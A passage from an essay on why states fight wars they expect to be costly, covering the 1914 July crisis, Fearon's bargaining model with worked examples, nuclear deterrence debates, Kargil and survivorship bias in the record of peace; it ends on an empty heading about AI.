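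Other German leaders worried a great deal about the harm a war could do. In a passage reproduced in Schools History's *Bulow on the policies of war and peace*, Bülow wrote that "no war in Europe can bring us much". He thought Germany would gain nothing by conquering more Slav or French territory, because the annexed peoples would weaken it from within, and that a defeat might bring down the dynasty. This was close to Angell's conclusion, though Bülow argued from politics rather than from banking. He made an exception for wars in which Germany's honour was at stake, which a government in a crisis can nearly always persuade itself is the case.

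In a memorandum to Bethmann dated 29 July 1914, the younger Moltke expressed both fear of a war and willingness to fight one. He wrote that only a miracle could now prevent a war that would destroy almost all of European civilisation "for decades to come" (Moltke 1914, published in translation by German History in Documents as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). He blamed Russia and insisted that Germany could not desert Austria-Hungary. He also complained that Germany's military position was worsening by the day, and asked the government to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to fight.

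Moltke was writing to push the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, towards mobilisation, and he exaggerated Austria's patience and Russia's cunning. But he probably meant what he wrote about how destructive the war would be, since exaggerating that could only make Bethmann hesitate. He accepted much of what Bloch had said about the consequences of a great war, and treated such a war as a misfortune that Germany had to meet on the best possible terms.

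### Grey's case against neutrality

Grey explained the government's policy to the House of Commons on 3 August 1914, the day before Britain declared war. According to The Independent (2014), the House was fearful and confused, and still believed Britain could avoid the war. Grey spoke mainly about Britain's obligations to France and Belgium, and about the danger of a single power dominating Western Europe. He also compared the cost of fighting with the cost of staying out.

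Grey said that Britain, with its powerful fleet, would "suffer but little more" by going to war than by standing aside. Hansard (1914), the official record of the debate, shows that he expected foreign trade to stop in either case, "because there is no trade at the other end". The nations of the Continent would be putting all their people and wealth into the struggle, so they could not buy and sell as they did in peacetime. He called the harm that an enemy ship could do to British trade "infinitesimal" by comparison.

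Grey was relying on Angell's premise of economic interdependence. Angell had used it to warn Germans that ruining London would also hurt Berlin. Grey warned the British that the ruin of the Continent would hurt them whether or not they fought, and said that no neutrality would save any country from the suffering to come. The expected damage was therefore no reason for Britain to stay out.

Suppose that a war on the Continent would cost Britain 50 in lost trade and credit whether or not it fought, and that fighting would cost another 5. Fighting would then cost 55 more than peace. But Germany and Russia were already at war on 3 August, so Britain could no longer choose peace in Europe, and fighting would cost only 5 more than staying neutral. Anyone who thought a German victory would harm Britain by more than 5 would choose to fight. If Britain had traded twice as much with the Continent,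 the 50 might have become 100, but the difference between fighting and neutrality would have stayed about the same.

Economic ties to the Continent therefore gave Britain a strong reason to prevent a war between other countries, but a much weaker reason to stay out once one had started. Grey had acted on the first reason when he proposed mediation in July. He also rejected the idea that Britain could save its strength and intervene at the end to put things right. He thought Britain would by then lack the material means to do so and would have lost the respect of other countries.

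The financial panic in London, which broke out while Britain was still neutral, seemed to support him. But over the following years the warring countries kept trading, and bought enormous quantities of food and munitions abroad. American exports more than doubled between 1914 and 1917, and the United States was neutral for most of that time. A neutral Britain would have lost some of its best customers, but it could have sold a great deal to both sides.

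Grey underestimated the extra harm from fighting even more badly. He assumed Britain would fight mainly at sea, and he told the House that the government had made no commitment to send an army abroad. Britain sent one within days and eventually fielded millions of men. About 800,000 British soldiers and sailors died, and the national debt grew more than tenfold. This was far more harm than the loss of trade from staying out would have done, though neutrality might also have had terrible consequences if Germany had won.

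None of the first speakers to answer Grey challenged his comparison. Andrew Bonar Law promised the support of the Conservative opposition. Ramsay MacDonald, speaking for Labour, said that Britain should have stayed neutral, that Grey had not shown the country to be in danger, and that statesmen always appealed to honour when they wanted a war. He asked what would become of Russia's power in Europe after an Allied victory, but did not raise the cost of the war.

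The comparison let Grey answer the bankers who were begging ministers to stay out, but it probably did not decide his policy, since he cared more about France and Belgium. On 23 July he had used the prospect of general ruin to urge restraint on Austria-Hungary, but by 3 August he was using it to argue that Britain had little to lose by joining in.

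## Why states fight wars they know will be costly

Many of the leaders of 1914 expected a terrible war and went ahead anyway. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that a belief that victory would be worth the losses does not fully explain such a choice. Because war destroys lives and wealth, both sides would do better to agree in advance on roughly the result that fighting would bring. Even if both expected to gain from a war, they could have gained more from a deal, so a full explanation of the war has to include why they did not make one.

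### The bargain both sides should prefer

Gartzke and colleagues took their example of a quarrel over $100 from Fearon, who also stated the argument in general form. Suppose state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a disputed prize, and a war would cost each side 10 per cent of the prize's value. War is worth 50 per cent of the prize to A and 30 per cent to B. Both would do better than war under any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent. If war would cost each side 25 per cent, the range widens to between 35 and 85 per cent.

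Higher costs therefore widen the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. The bankruptcy and famine that Bloch predicted would widen it, and it would also be wider if Angell was right that conquest is worthless, because Fearon measures costs relative to what the winner would gain. A $20 loss is 10 per cent of a $200 prize but 20 per cent of a $100 prize.

Two states may fail to agree even when both would prefer many possible settlements to war, because each wants the best terms it can get and may risk war to get them. Bloch and Angell gave governments strong reasons to seek a settlement but said little about what might prevent one.

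### Why the bargain may fail

Fearon considered three obstacles to a peaceful settlement. The first is private information, which is what only a government itself knows about its army or determination. Governments could avoid a miscalculation by sharing this information, but they have reasons to lie. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise.

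Russia and Japan failed to agree in 1904 partly for this reason. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed its boasts, and revealing how it planned to win would have ruined the plan.

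A government can show it is serious with a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, but doing so can itself cause a war. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Some prizes also seem impossible to divide. The crisis that led to the Franco-German War of 1870 began over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon thought that governments could nearly always find a compromise by adding money or concessions on other matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further, arguing that if one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning the throne by war, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the losses of war. But the loser of the lottery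 might refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

Robert Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. Fearon's simplest example of a commitment problem is two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Territory can create the same problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

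Powell also thinks private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because the two sides learn a lot about each other by fighting. By 1916 neither side on the western front could have had many illusions about the other's strength. But the Allies could not have relied on a German promise to leave Belgium alone in the future, and Germany did not want to give up its hold there.

### A worked example of preventive war

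A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war now would settle who gets it in both. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning now but only a 0.3 chance in the second period. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, the declining state can expect 1.6 minus 0.1, or 1.5, from fighting now.

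To avoid war, the rising state could give the declining state the whole prize in the first period and promise it 0.55 of the prize in the second. The declining state would then get 1.55 in total and the rising state 0.45, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from a war now, so both would gain. But once the rising state is stronger, it can get 0.6 by fighting (a 0.7 chance of winning, minus its cost of 0.1), so it will not settle for 0.45. It can be relied on to give up at most 0.4 in the second period. Peace is then worth at most 1.4 to the declining state, less than the 1.5 it would get from war now, so it attacks.

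In general, if the declining state's chances are *p* now and *q* later, war now gives it 2*p* minus its own cost. The best peace that its rival would honour gives it 1 + *q* plus the rival's cost. War follows if

2*p* − *q* − 1 > the two sides' costs added together.

In the example, the left side is 0.3, so total costs of 0.2 do not prevent war but total costs of 0.4 do. If the prize is worth less than 1 in each period, the left side shrinks in proportion. In the table, the chance of winning now stays at 0.8 and the other values vary.

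| Case | Prize in each period | Chance later | Gain from fighting now | Total costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | war |
| Bloch: costs double | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | peace |
| Bloch, with a steeper decline | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | war |
| Angell: prize halves | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | peace |
| Angell, with a steeper decline | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | war |

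In the model, either man's argument alone can prevent a war unless the decline is fast enough to outweigh it. Both together would prevent war even with the steeper decline, since the gain of 0.25 would be less than the costs of 0.4.

Angell's argument also addressed only some of the reasons states fought. He could argue that taking a province would bring a government no money, but this did not make its neighbour's growing army less of a threat. If governments had believed Bloch's claim that nobody could win on the battlefield, it would have done more for peace than his warnings of ruin. If the declining state's chance of winning now falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it gains nothing by attacking, however small its losses.

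The formula also makes peace look easier than it may be, because it assumes that the declining state gets the best terms its rival would grant. In Fearon's version, the rising state offers only just enough to prevent a war. If war costs each side 0.2, the declining state can then expect 0.1 in the second period. Peace is worth 1.1 and war now is worth 1.4, so it attacks, although the same costs prevented war in the table. The high cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also forces the state to accept worse terms later. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and that it need not fear being attacked.

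A declining state has more reason to fight when it expects to remain weaker for longer. Suppose ten periods follow the shift in power instead of one, and the state has a 46 per cent chance of winning now and 30 per cent later. It would expect 5.06 from war, before costs, and at most 4 plus its rival's cost from peace. It would fight unless the two sides' costs together exceeded 1.06, about a tenth of the whole prize. A German general who thought his country would probably lose could still have reasoned this way if he was sure its chances were getting worse.

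### When freer trade raises the danger

Trade can make an early attack more tempting because it increases what the winner gains. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) model a declining state and a rising state that share a market. The rising state can remove its trade barriers, which permanently enlarges the market. If the two states fight, the winner takes the whole market from then on. Liu and Wen mainly intend the model to describe trade wars, but say it can also describe a military conflict.

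If trade barriers halve the prize in the two-period example, as in the fourth row of the table, total costs of 0.2 are enough to keep the peace. If the rising state removes the barriers, the prize returns to 1, the gain from fighting rises to 0.3, and the declining state attacks. A rising state may therefore keep some barriers on purpose if it would get more from a smaller market in peace than from a war over a larger one.

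This result assumes that a victor can take over a market and that the cost of war stays the same when trade grows. Angell would have rejected both assumptions. If removing the barriers also gave both sides more business to lose, and so raised the total cost of war from 0.2 to 0.35, the declining state would not attack.

Liqun Liu and Tusi Wen apply their model to the United States and China. They argue that China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 removed barriers that had kept the peace, and so prepared the way for the trade war of 2018. The sequence fits their argument, but it is a single case, and American politics also changed a great deal in those seventeen years.

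Before 1914, trade and lending more clearly strengthened Russia than they increased what Germany could gain from a war. Germans who did business with Russia contributed to its growth, which German generals feared.

### Vienna decides to fight Serbia

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped arm him and his accomplices. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars, which made Austro-Hungarian leaders more fearful about the empire's own South Slavs. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of the general staff, had called for war against Serbia some twenty-five times in 1913. He believed Austria-Hungary's chances had been better in 1909 and were getting worse.

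Austria-Hungary could in theory have struck a bargain with Serbia, but its leaders did not think Serbia would keep it. Serbia had promised in March 1909 to live as a good neighbour, and the Austrians thought it had been breaking that promise ever since. When ministers met on 7 July 1914, all except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, agreed that even a humiliating diplomatic defeat for Serbia would be worthless. They decided to make demands that Serbia would have to refuse, and Tisza gave way a week later.

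One demand was that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on Serbian soil. This could have helped make a settlement enforceable, but its drafters expected Serbia to reject it. Serbia accepted most of the other demands on 25 July but rejected this one, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

### Berlin's support and the fear of 1917

Austria-Hungary was very unlikely to attack Serbia, and risk war with Russia, without German help. On 5 July the Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador that Austria-Hungary could count on Germany even if Russia intervened, and Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this the next day. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque".

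German leaders did not want to lose their only dependable ally, and they were afraid of Russia's growth. Russia was due to finish enlarging its army by 1917, and new railways would carry its troops to the frontier much faster. Germany's plan to attack France first depended on Russia mobilising slowly, so the plan would soon be useless.

Russia could in principle have appeased Germany by promising to hold back in the Balkans after 1917. Fearon thinks nobody would have bothered to propose this, because nobody could have enforced it. A stronger Russia could have demanded more, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept. A rising state can also make itself less threatening by giving up part of its new strength, for example by delaying its railways. But France had tied its loans to Russia's railways because it wanted the Russian army to arrive quickly.

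German leaders also thought Russia might be bluffing. On 18 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". In the same message he predicted that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came. Both of Fearon's main obstacles affected his thinking. He discounted Russia's threats because he expected it to exaggerate, and he was willing to risk being wrong because he thought Germany's position would only get worse.

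### Russia mobilises

On 21 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Fearon notes that the warning had little effect in Berlin because everyone there knew Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight.

When Russian ministers met on 24 July, after seeing Austria-Hungary's demands, several argued that earlier concessions had only encouraged Germany to ask for more. A government that thinks a reputation for yielding will invite further demands may fight over something it would otherwise give up.

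Russia then turned to a costly signal, general mobilisation. The Tsar approved it on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. This proved that Russia was serious, but it came too late to prevent war. Germany had to attack France before the Russian army was ready, so its generals treated Russian mobilisation as the start of the war. Bethmann had feared this on 26 July, when he told his assistant that France and Britain might back Russia without really believing that for Germany, mobilisation meant war.

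Fearon accepts that the belief Van Evera emphasised, that striking first brings an advantage, made the crisis more dangerous. This belief narrows the range of bargains that can keep the peace, because each side needs a better deal to give up the chance of attacking first. But Fearon does not think it caused the war alone. The powers had been at peace for years with the same weapons, and leaders began to worry about losing a head start only late in the crisis.

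### France and Britain

The French president, Raymond Poincaré, visited St Petersburg from 20 to 23 July and assured his hosts that France would stand by the alliance. If Russia fought alone and lost, France would be left to face a much stronger Germany by itself. On 31 July Germany asked whether France would stay neutral in a Russo-German war. The German ambassador had orders, if France agreed, to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a guarantee until that war was over. France replied that it would act according to its interests, so the ambassador never made the demand. No French government could have accepted it, because handing over the fortresses would have left France almost defenceless if Germany broke its word. Germany declared war on France on 3 August.

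Germany also offered Britain a bargain. On 29 July Bethmann told the British ambassador that if Britain stayed neutral, Germany would take no French territory in Europe, but he would not promise the same about French colonies. Grey refused. Once Germany had beaten France, Britain would have had little power to hold it to the promise.

On the same day, Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stand aside. An earlier and clearer warning might have made Berlin more careful. Fearon attributes the delay partly to Bethmann, who pretended to support mediation so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. But Grey could not have said with certainty what Britain would do, because until the beginning of August most of the cabinet opposed going to war. In Fearon's model, a government knows whether it is willing to fight and may hide this, but the British government had not yet decided.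 Germany's demand for passage through Belgium on 2 August, and its invasion two days later, persuaded most of the doubters.

### Was it a preventive war?

Historians disagree about how much Germany's decision to go to war was an attempt to stop Russia from growing stronger. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had wanted a war and used the July 1914 crisis to start one. He pointed to a meeting in December 1912 at which the younger Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Bethmann later told a liberal politician that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive.

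Other evidence suggests that German leaders would have been satisfied with less. They hoped for a local war, which would have weakened Russia's influence and perhaps its alliance with France. Zagare, in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, concludes from a game-theoretic model that a general war broke out because Austria-Hungary and Germany believed Russia would stand aside in the end. When the Kaiser read Serbia's reply on 28 July, he wrote that it removed every reason for war. He proposed that the Austrians merely occupy Belgrade as a guarantee.

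Germany had also passed up a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan and was in revolution, and its recovery was foreseeable. A government set on preventive war should have attacked then. This evidence best fits Fearon's view that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

Russia's behaviour is harder to explain. If time was on its side, it should have made concessions in 1914 and waited for 1917. The two sides' chances of winning must add up to one, so if Germany's were falling, its enemies' were rising. Yet all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, a paradox that Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, thinks exposes the limits of bargaining theory. According to his research institute's notice, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*,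 he explains the paradox by domestic politics and anxiety about allies. A government might expect its own army to improve but fear that its ally would be less willing to fight later. Offensive war plans also encouraged every government to see preventive war as a way out of its fears, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

Jack Levy questioned Snyder's account in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Snyder and Levy 2015). The paradox is weaker for Russia than for Germany. Russian ministers knew that their army was not ready, so they need not have thought 1914 a good year for war. They seem to have thought that giving way again would be worse than fighting too early.

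### Honour, private gain and allies

Fearon treated each state as a single person who weighs costs against gains, but he did not claim that real governments always do this. Conrad wrote to the woman he loved that the war would be a hopeless struggle, but that such an old monarchy and such a glorious army could not perish without glory. He already expected to lose, so Bloch's and Angell's arguments could not have deterred him.

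Leaders may also gain from a war that leaves their country worse off. Powell describes a ruling group that keeps most of the country's wealth as long as it stays in power. Suppose it takes 80 per cent while in power and 20 per cent if it falls. A war would bring the country 63 on average, and a settlement would bring it 73. Under the settlement, the group has an even chance of staying in power, so it expects half of the 73, or 36.5. If victory would raise that chance to 90 per cent, it expects 74 per cent of the 63, or about 46.6. It therefore chooses war, although the country would be better off with the settlement.

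The hope of political gain at home probably mattered less in 1914 than this suggests. In Germany, some conservatives hoped victory would strengthen the throne, but Bethmann thought war was more likely to strengthen the socialists. In Russia, the former interior minister Pyotr Durnovo warned the Tsar in February 1914 that war with Germany would end in revolution. The revolutions of 1917 and 1918 proved both men right. But the men who chose war did not have to fight in it and could expect others to suffer most of the hunger and nearly all of the casualties.

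Preventing a war could also be expensive. Powell points out that most models of war include the cost of fighting but omit the cost of deterrence, meaning the forces a state must maintain to prevent an attack. If deterrence costs 3 a year for thirty years, a war that costs 50 and would end the threat may look cheaper to a government that is confident of winning. Austria-Hungary had spent heavily on calling up troops during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913, and many of its leaders did not want to pay for another mobilisation without a war. Bloch had argued for disarmament by warning that armaments would slowly ruin Europe even if peace lasted, but a general could take the same warning as a reason to end the expense by going to war.

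Alliances let one state start a war in which its allies would bear some of the losses. Suppose that crushing Serbia is worth 10 to Austria-Hungary, and that attacking brings a 40 per cent chance of a general war, in which Austria-Hungary would lose 15 and Germany 40. Austria-Hungary's expected loss is 6, so it expects to gain 4 overall and attacks. Germany's expected loss is 16, so the two allies together can expect to be 12 worse off. Incentives like these would produce the loss of control that Gartzke and Lupu describe.

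But Germany could have withheld its approval, as it had in 1912. It gave up this control over Austria-Hungary in early July and tried to recover it at the end of the month. On the night of 29 July Bethmann began urging Vienna to negotiate with Russia. The next day Moltke urged Vienna to mobilise, and the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, asked who was in charge in Berlin. Austria-Hungary followed Moltke's advice.

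## How nuclear deterrence differs from the fear of war before 1914

Since 1945 no two great powers with nuclear weapons have fought a full-scale war. The United States built the bomb first, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and China did in 1964. Their forces have occasionally killed each other, as when Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans in the Korean War and when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. Neither clash grew into a war like those of 1914 or 1939. This record is the best evidence that very destructive weapons can keep the peace, as Nobel and Bloch had hoped.

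### Why Waltz and Jervis credit the weapons

In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz agreed with Angell that war may not pay, but said this was hard for states to learn. He thought they had finally learned it because of nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return, often fails with conventional weapons because the threatened damage is "distant, limited, and problematic". A government that starts a nuclear war is unsure of its survival, not just of victory. The planners of 1914 had to estimate the strength of armies, railways and allies, while a nuclear planner only has to count the warheads that the enemy can deliver, since each could wreck a city. An error in the count hardly matters, because losing two cities would be as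 unacceptable as losing ten.

Waltz argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that a government can be deterred without being sure that the other side would retaliate. Ministers hoping for a victory worth 30 might accept a one-in-five chance of a long war that would mean a loss of 100, since the expected loss is only 20. But if a nuclear war would mean a loss of 5,000, even a one-in-a-hundred chance makes the expected loss 50, and they hold back. Losses on this scale also remove the case for preventive war, because however fast a state is declining, it can gain no more by attacking than the whole of what is in dispute.

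Waltz thought it also helped that there were only two rival superpowers. Each knew who its enemy was, whereas in 1914 Bethmann Hollweg could hope that other powers would not unite against Germany. Trade cannot explain the peace between the superpowers, because by Waltz's account they were less involved in each other's economies than any earlier great powers had been. The peace has now outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years, which suggests that a two-power rivalry was not essential either.

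In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Robert Jervis named three differences between a nuclear war and earlier wars: it would destroy far more, it would spare neither side, and the destruction could happen within days or hours. Britain and France did not expect to gain from the war they entered in 1939, but they were better off fighting than letting the Nazis win. Jervis thought this could not be true of any country in an all-out nuclear war. Speed matters because a government in a slow war can still open negotiations when its losses become unbearable. In the First World War such attempts failed until the losses were already enormous, but the possibility of stopping early makes a war less frightening to start.

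### Mueller's case against the weapons

Jervis was answering John Mueller, who argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the great powers would have stayed at peace without the bomb. In his account, the Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and nobody who remembered it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union had both won that war and were content with what they held. Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to direct conquest, and both sides feared that a small war would grow.

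Mueller compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and the fifth. The higher jump may be more terrifying, he wrote, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will do neither. He thought American industry would have deterred Stalin even without nuclear weapons. During the Second World War it had supplied the Soviet Union with more than 400,000 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. Even if Stalin had overrun Western Europe, Mueller argued, he could not have stopped the Americans from mobilising and wearing him down over several years.

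One objection is that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replied that Germany, Japan and Italy had wanted to expand, while the only powers able to start a world war after 1945 were satisfied. Jervis agreed that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, but pointed out that satisfied states have still gone to war when each felt threatened by the other's efforts to make itself secure.

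Jervis also rejected the comparison with the fifth floor. Most Germans and Japanese survived the war their governments had started, and many later prospered. Conventional wars can also be short. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and Israel beat its neighbours in six days in 1967. Without nuclear weapons, general staffs would have kept looking for a way to win quickly, as Schlieffen did.

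Mueller's argument is strongest for the first years after 1945, when exhausted countries had little reason to fight. It weakens with time, since few people now remember the war. He conceded that nuclear weapons might be useful insurance against another Hitler. In a later essay, the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, he called the belief that they had prevented a third world war a "grand counterfactual". His own belief that peace would have lasted without them is also a counterfactual, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* notes that nobody can prove it right or wrong.

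### Conditions that Europe did not meet in 1914

Waltz's and Jervis's arguments imply that destructiveness deters reliably only under certain conditions. The table compares the great powers of 1914 with two nuclear powers facing an all-out war.

| The damage is... | Two nuclear powers | Great powers in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| immediate | Yes: hours or days | No: most of it took years |
| near certain | Yes: no defence could stop every warhead | No: it depended on a long war, and on who lost |
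| visible in advance | Yes: Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later tests | Partly: Bloch and the elder Moltke predicted it, but nobody had seen it |
| unavoidable by striking first | Yes, if enough weapons would survive | No: generals hoped to avoid a long war by attacking early |
| borne by those who decide | Yes: capitals would be among the first targets | Mostly not: soldiers and poor civilians suffered most |

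Near certainty here refers to the enemy's ability to inflict the damage, so it is compatible with Waltz's view that a small risk of the enemy doing so is enough to deter. In 1914 even the ability was in doubt, because a quick German victory would have left France unable to wear Germany down.

Joseph Nye (2014), in *Inevitability and War*, compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball that shows leaders the world after a war. He suggested that the emperors might have been more prudent in 1914 if they had foreseen that they would lose their thrones. But Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, expected defeat and still wanted to fight, so foresight would not have restrained everyone.

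Whether a country can avoid the damage by striking first depends on how its enemy deploys its weapons. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of a country's 200 warheads, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability, and countries protect it by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on land. Without it, each side would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, as the generals of 1914 had a reason to mobilise first.

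Leaders in 1914 ran a smaller personal risk than leaders facing nuclear war. The Bolsheviks shot the Tsar in 1918, but Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary died in bed at 86 and the Kaiser lived in comfortable Dutch exile until 1941. A nuclear war could kill a leader, his family and most of his government on its first day. He could not hope to enjoy a victory either. According to War on the Rocks, President Eisenhower concluded that "the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one".

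### The bomber in the 1930s

Mueller quoted the British writer Evan Luard, who asked why nuclear weapons should prevent war when poison gas and germ weapons had not done so before 1939. The bomber is even harder for believers in deterrence to explain, because many people in the 1930s expected it to destroy cities within days. Former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

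In 1937 British planners estimated that Germany could drop 600 tons of bombs a day for sixty days. They expected 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 dead, based on a rate of fifty casualties per ton from a few First World War raids. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians during the Second World War.

The fear of bombing did influence policy. During the Czechoslovak crisis of September 1938, the British government handed out about 38 million gas masks. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told his cabinet that while flying home from Germany he had looked down on thousands of London houses and wondered how he could protect them. At Munich he agreed to let Germany take the Czech borderlands. Fear of bombing was only one of his reasons, as he also doubted that the public would fight for Czechoslovakia.

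A year later Britain declared war anyway. By then it had a chain of radar stations and more modern fighters, so it might stop some of the bombers. Britain and Germany also hoped for mutual restraint, and they mostly avoided bombing each other's cities for the first eight months. Above all, British ministers had come to think that giving way again would be worse than fighting.

Hitler, who started the war, had less reason to be afraid. He told his generals in August 1939 that he had seen how weak his opponents were at Munich, and he expected them to back down over Poland. A threat that frightens the defender more than the attacker can encourage aggression. The damage expected in 1939 was immediate, but it was not nearly certain, and it did not frighten both sides equally.

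The bombing that followed killed several hundred thousand Germans without making their government surrender. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, finds strong evidence that attacks on civilians almost never work. This weakens the claim that destroying cities wins wars. It matters less for deterrence, because a government may endure bombing once it is at war and still refuse to start a war in which its cities would be bombed.

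### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February their prime ministers met in Lahore and talked of peace. But Sood (2026) recounts in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that Pakistan had begun preparing an attack before that winter. In the spring its soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet near Kargil. From there they could threaten the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri militants.

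India attacked uphill, used its air force, and had cleared the heights by 26 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) says the fighting lasted 74 days and caused more than a thousand casualties on each side. *The Kargil Conflict* reports about 700 dead, fewer than the 1,000 battlefield deaths that political scientists usually require to call a conflict a war. The Correlates of War project, a widely used list of wars, nevertheless includes it. Waltz claimed that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another, and treated Kashmir as bloodshed during a lasting peace. Whether Kargil contradicts his claim depends on where one draws the line between war and lesser conflict.

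Nuclear weapons did not prevent Pakistan's attack and may have encouraged it. Sood argues that Pakistan used them as "strategic immunity", expecting India to be too afraid of escalation to hit back hard. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this danger, now known as the stability-instability paradox, in the 1960s. The more certain two governments are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer each may feel in using limited force.

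Scholars disagree about why the fighting at Kargil stayed small. India's cabinet forbade its troops and aircraft to cross the Line of Control, although Indian forces had entered Pakistani territory in 1965 and 1971. Gerchicoff considers nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* denies that Kargil was a case of nuclear deterrence, but notes that India's army prepared a large counter-offensive elsewhere and was never ordered to launch it. India also had other reasons for restraint, since staying on its own side won it American support and by July it was retaking the heights without a wider war. Nuclear danger probably contributed, but the outcome does not show how much.

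India has since become less restrained. By Sood's account, it answered terrorist attacks with increasing force in 2016, 2019 and 2025, and Pakistan also responded more strongly in each of the last two crises. Sood still thinks both governments have contained these crises skilfully. All five conditions apply to an all-out nuclear war between India and Pakistan, but they give little protection against a step that either government expects to stay limited, just as Austria-Hungary and Germany hoped for a limited war in July 1914.

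### Luck and the missing observers

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports both sides of the debate. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were frightened and both made concessions, as Waltz and Jervis would expect. But at the height of the crisis an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. Jervis quotes Kennedy's remark, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

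Deterrence works partly because of near-misses like these. Jervis argued that leaders avoid crises because they know events may get out of control. That fear is reasonable only if the risk is real, and a real risk that recurs for long enough will probably end in disaster. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of war had been 4 per cent a year, they would have had only a 4 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but it cannot establish Waltz's claim that the probability of war "approaches zero".

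Even this evidence may be weaker than it looks. The war of 1914 left millions of people able to point out that the forecasts of peace had failed, but a nuclear war might leave few. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 4 per cent risk of war a year for 77 years, about 43 would stay at peace. If a war left a tenth as many historians as peace did, 31 per cent of all historians would look back on an unbroken peace. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, 90 per cent would. The lower risk makes a world about eleven times as likely to stay at peace, but it makes a historian only about three times as likely to look back on an unbroken peace. If wars left no historians, every historian would see an unbroken peace, however high the risk had been.

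## Whether AI's destructive power would restrain governments and developers

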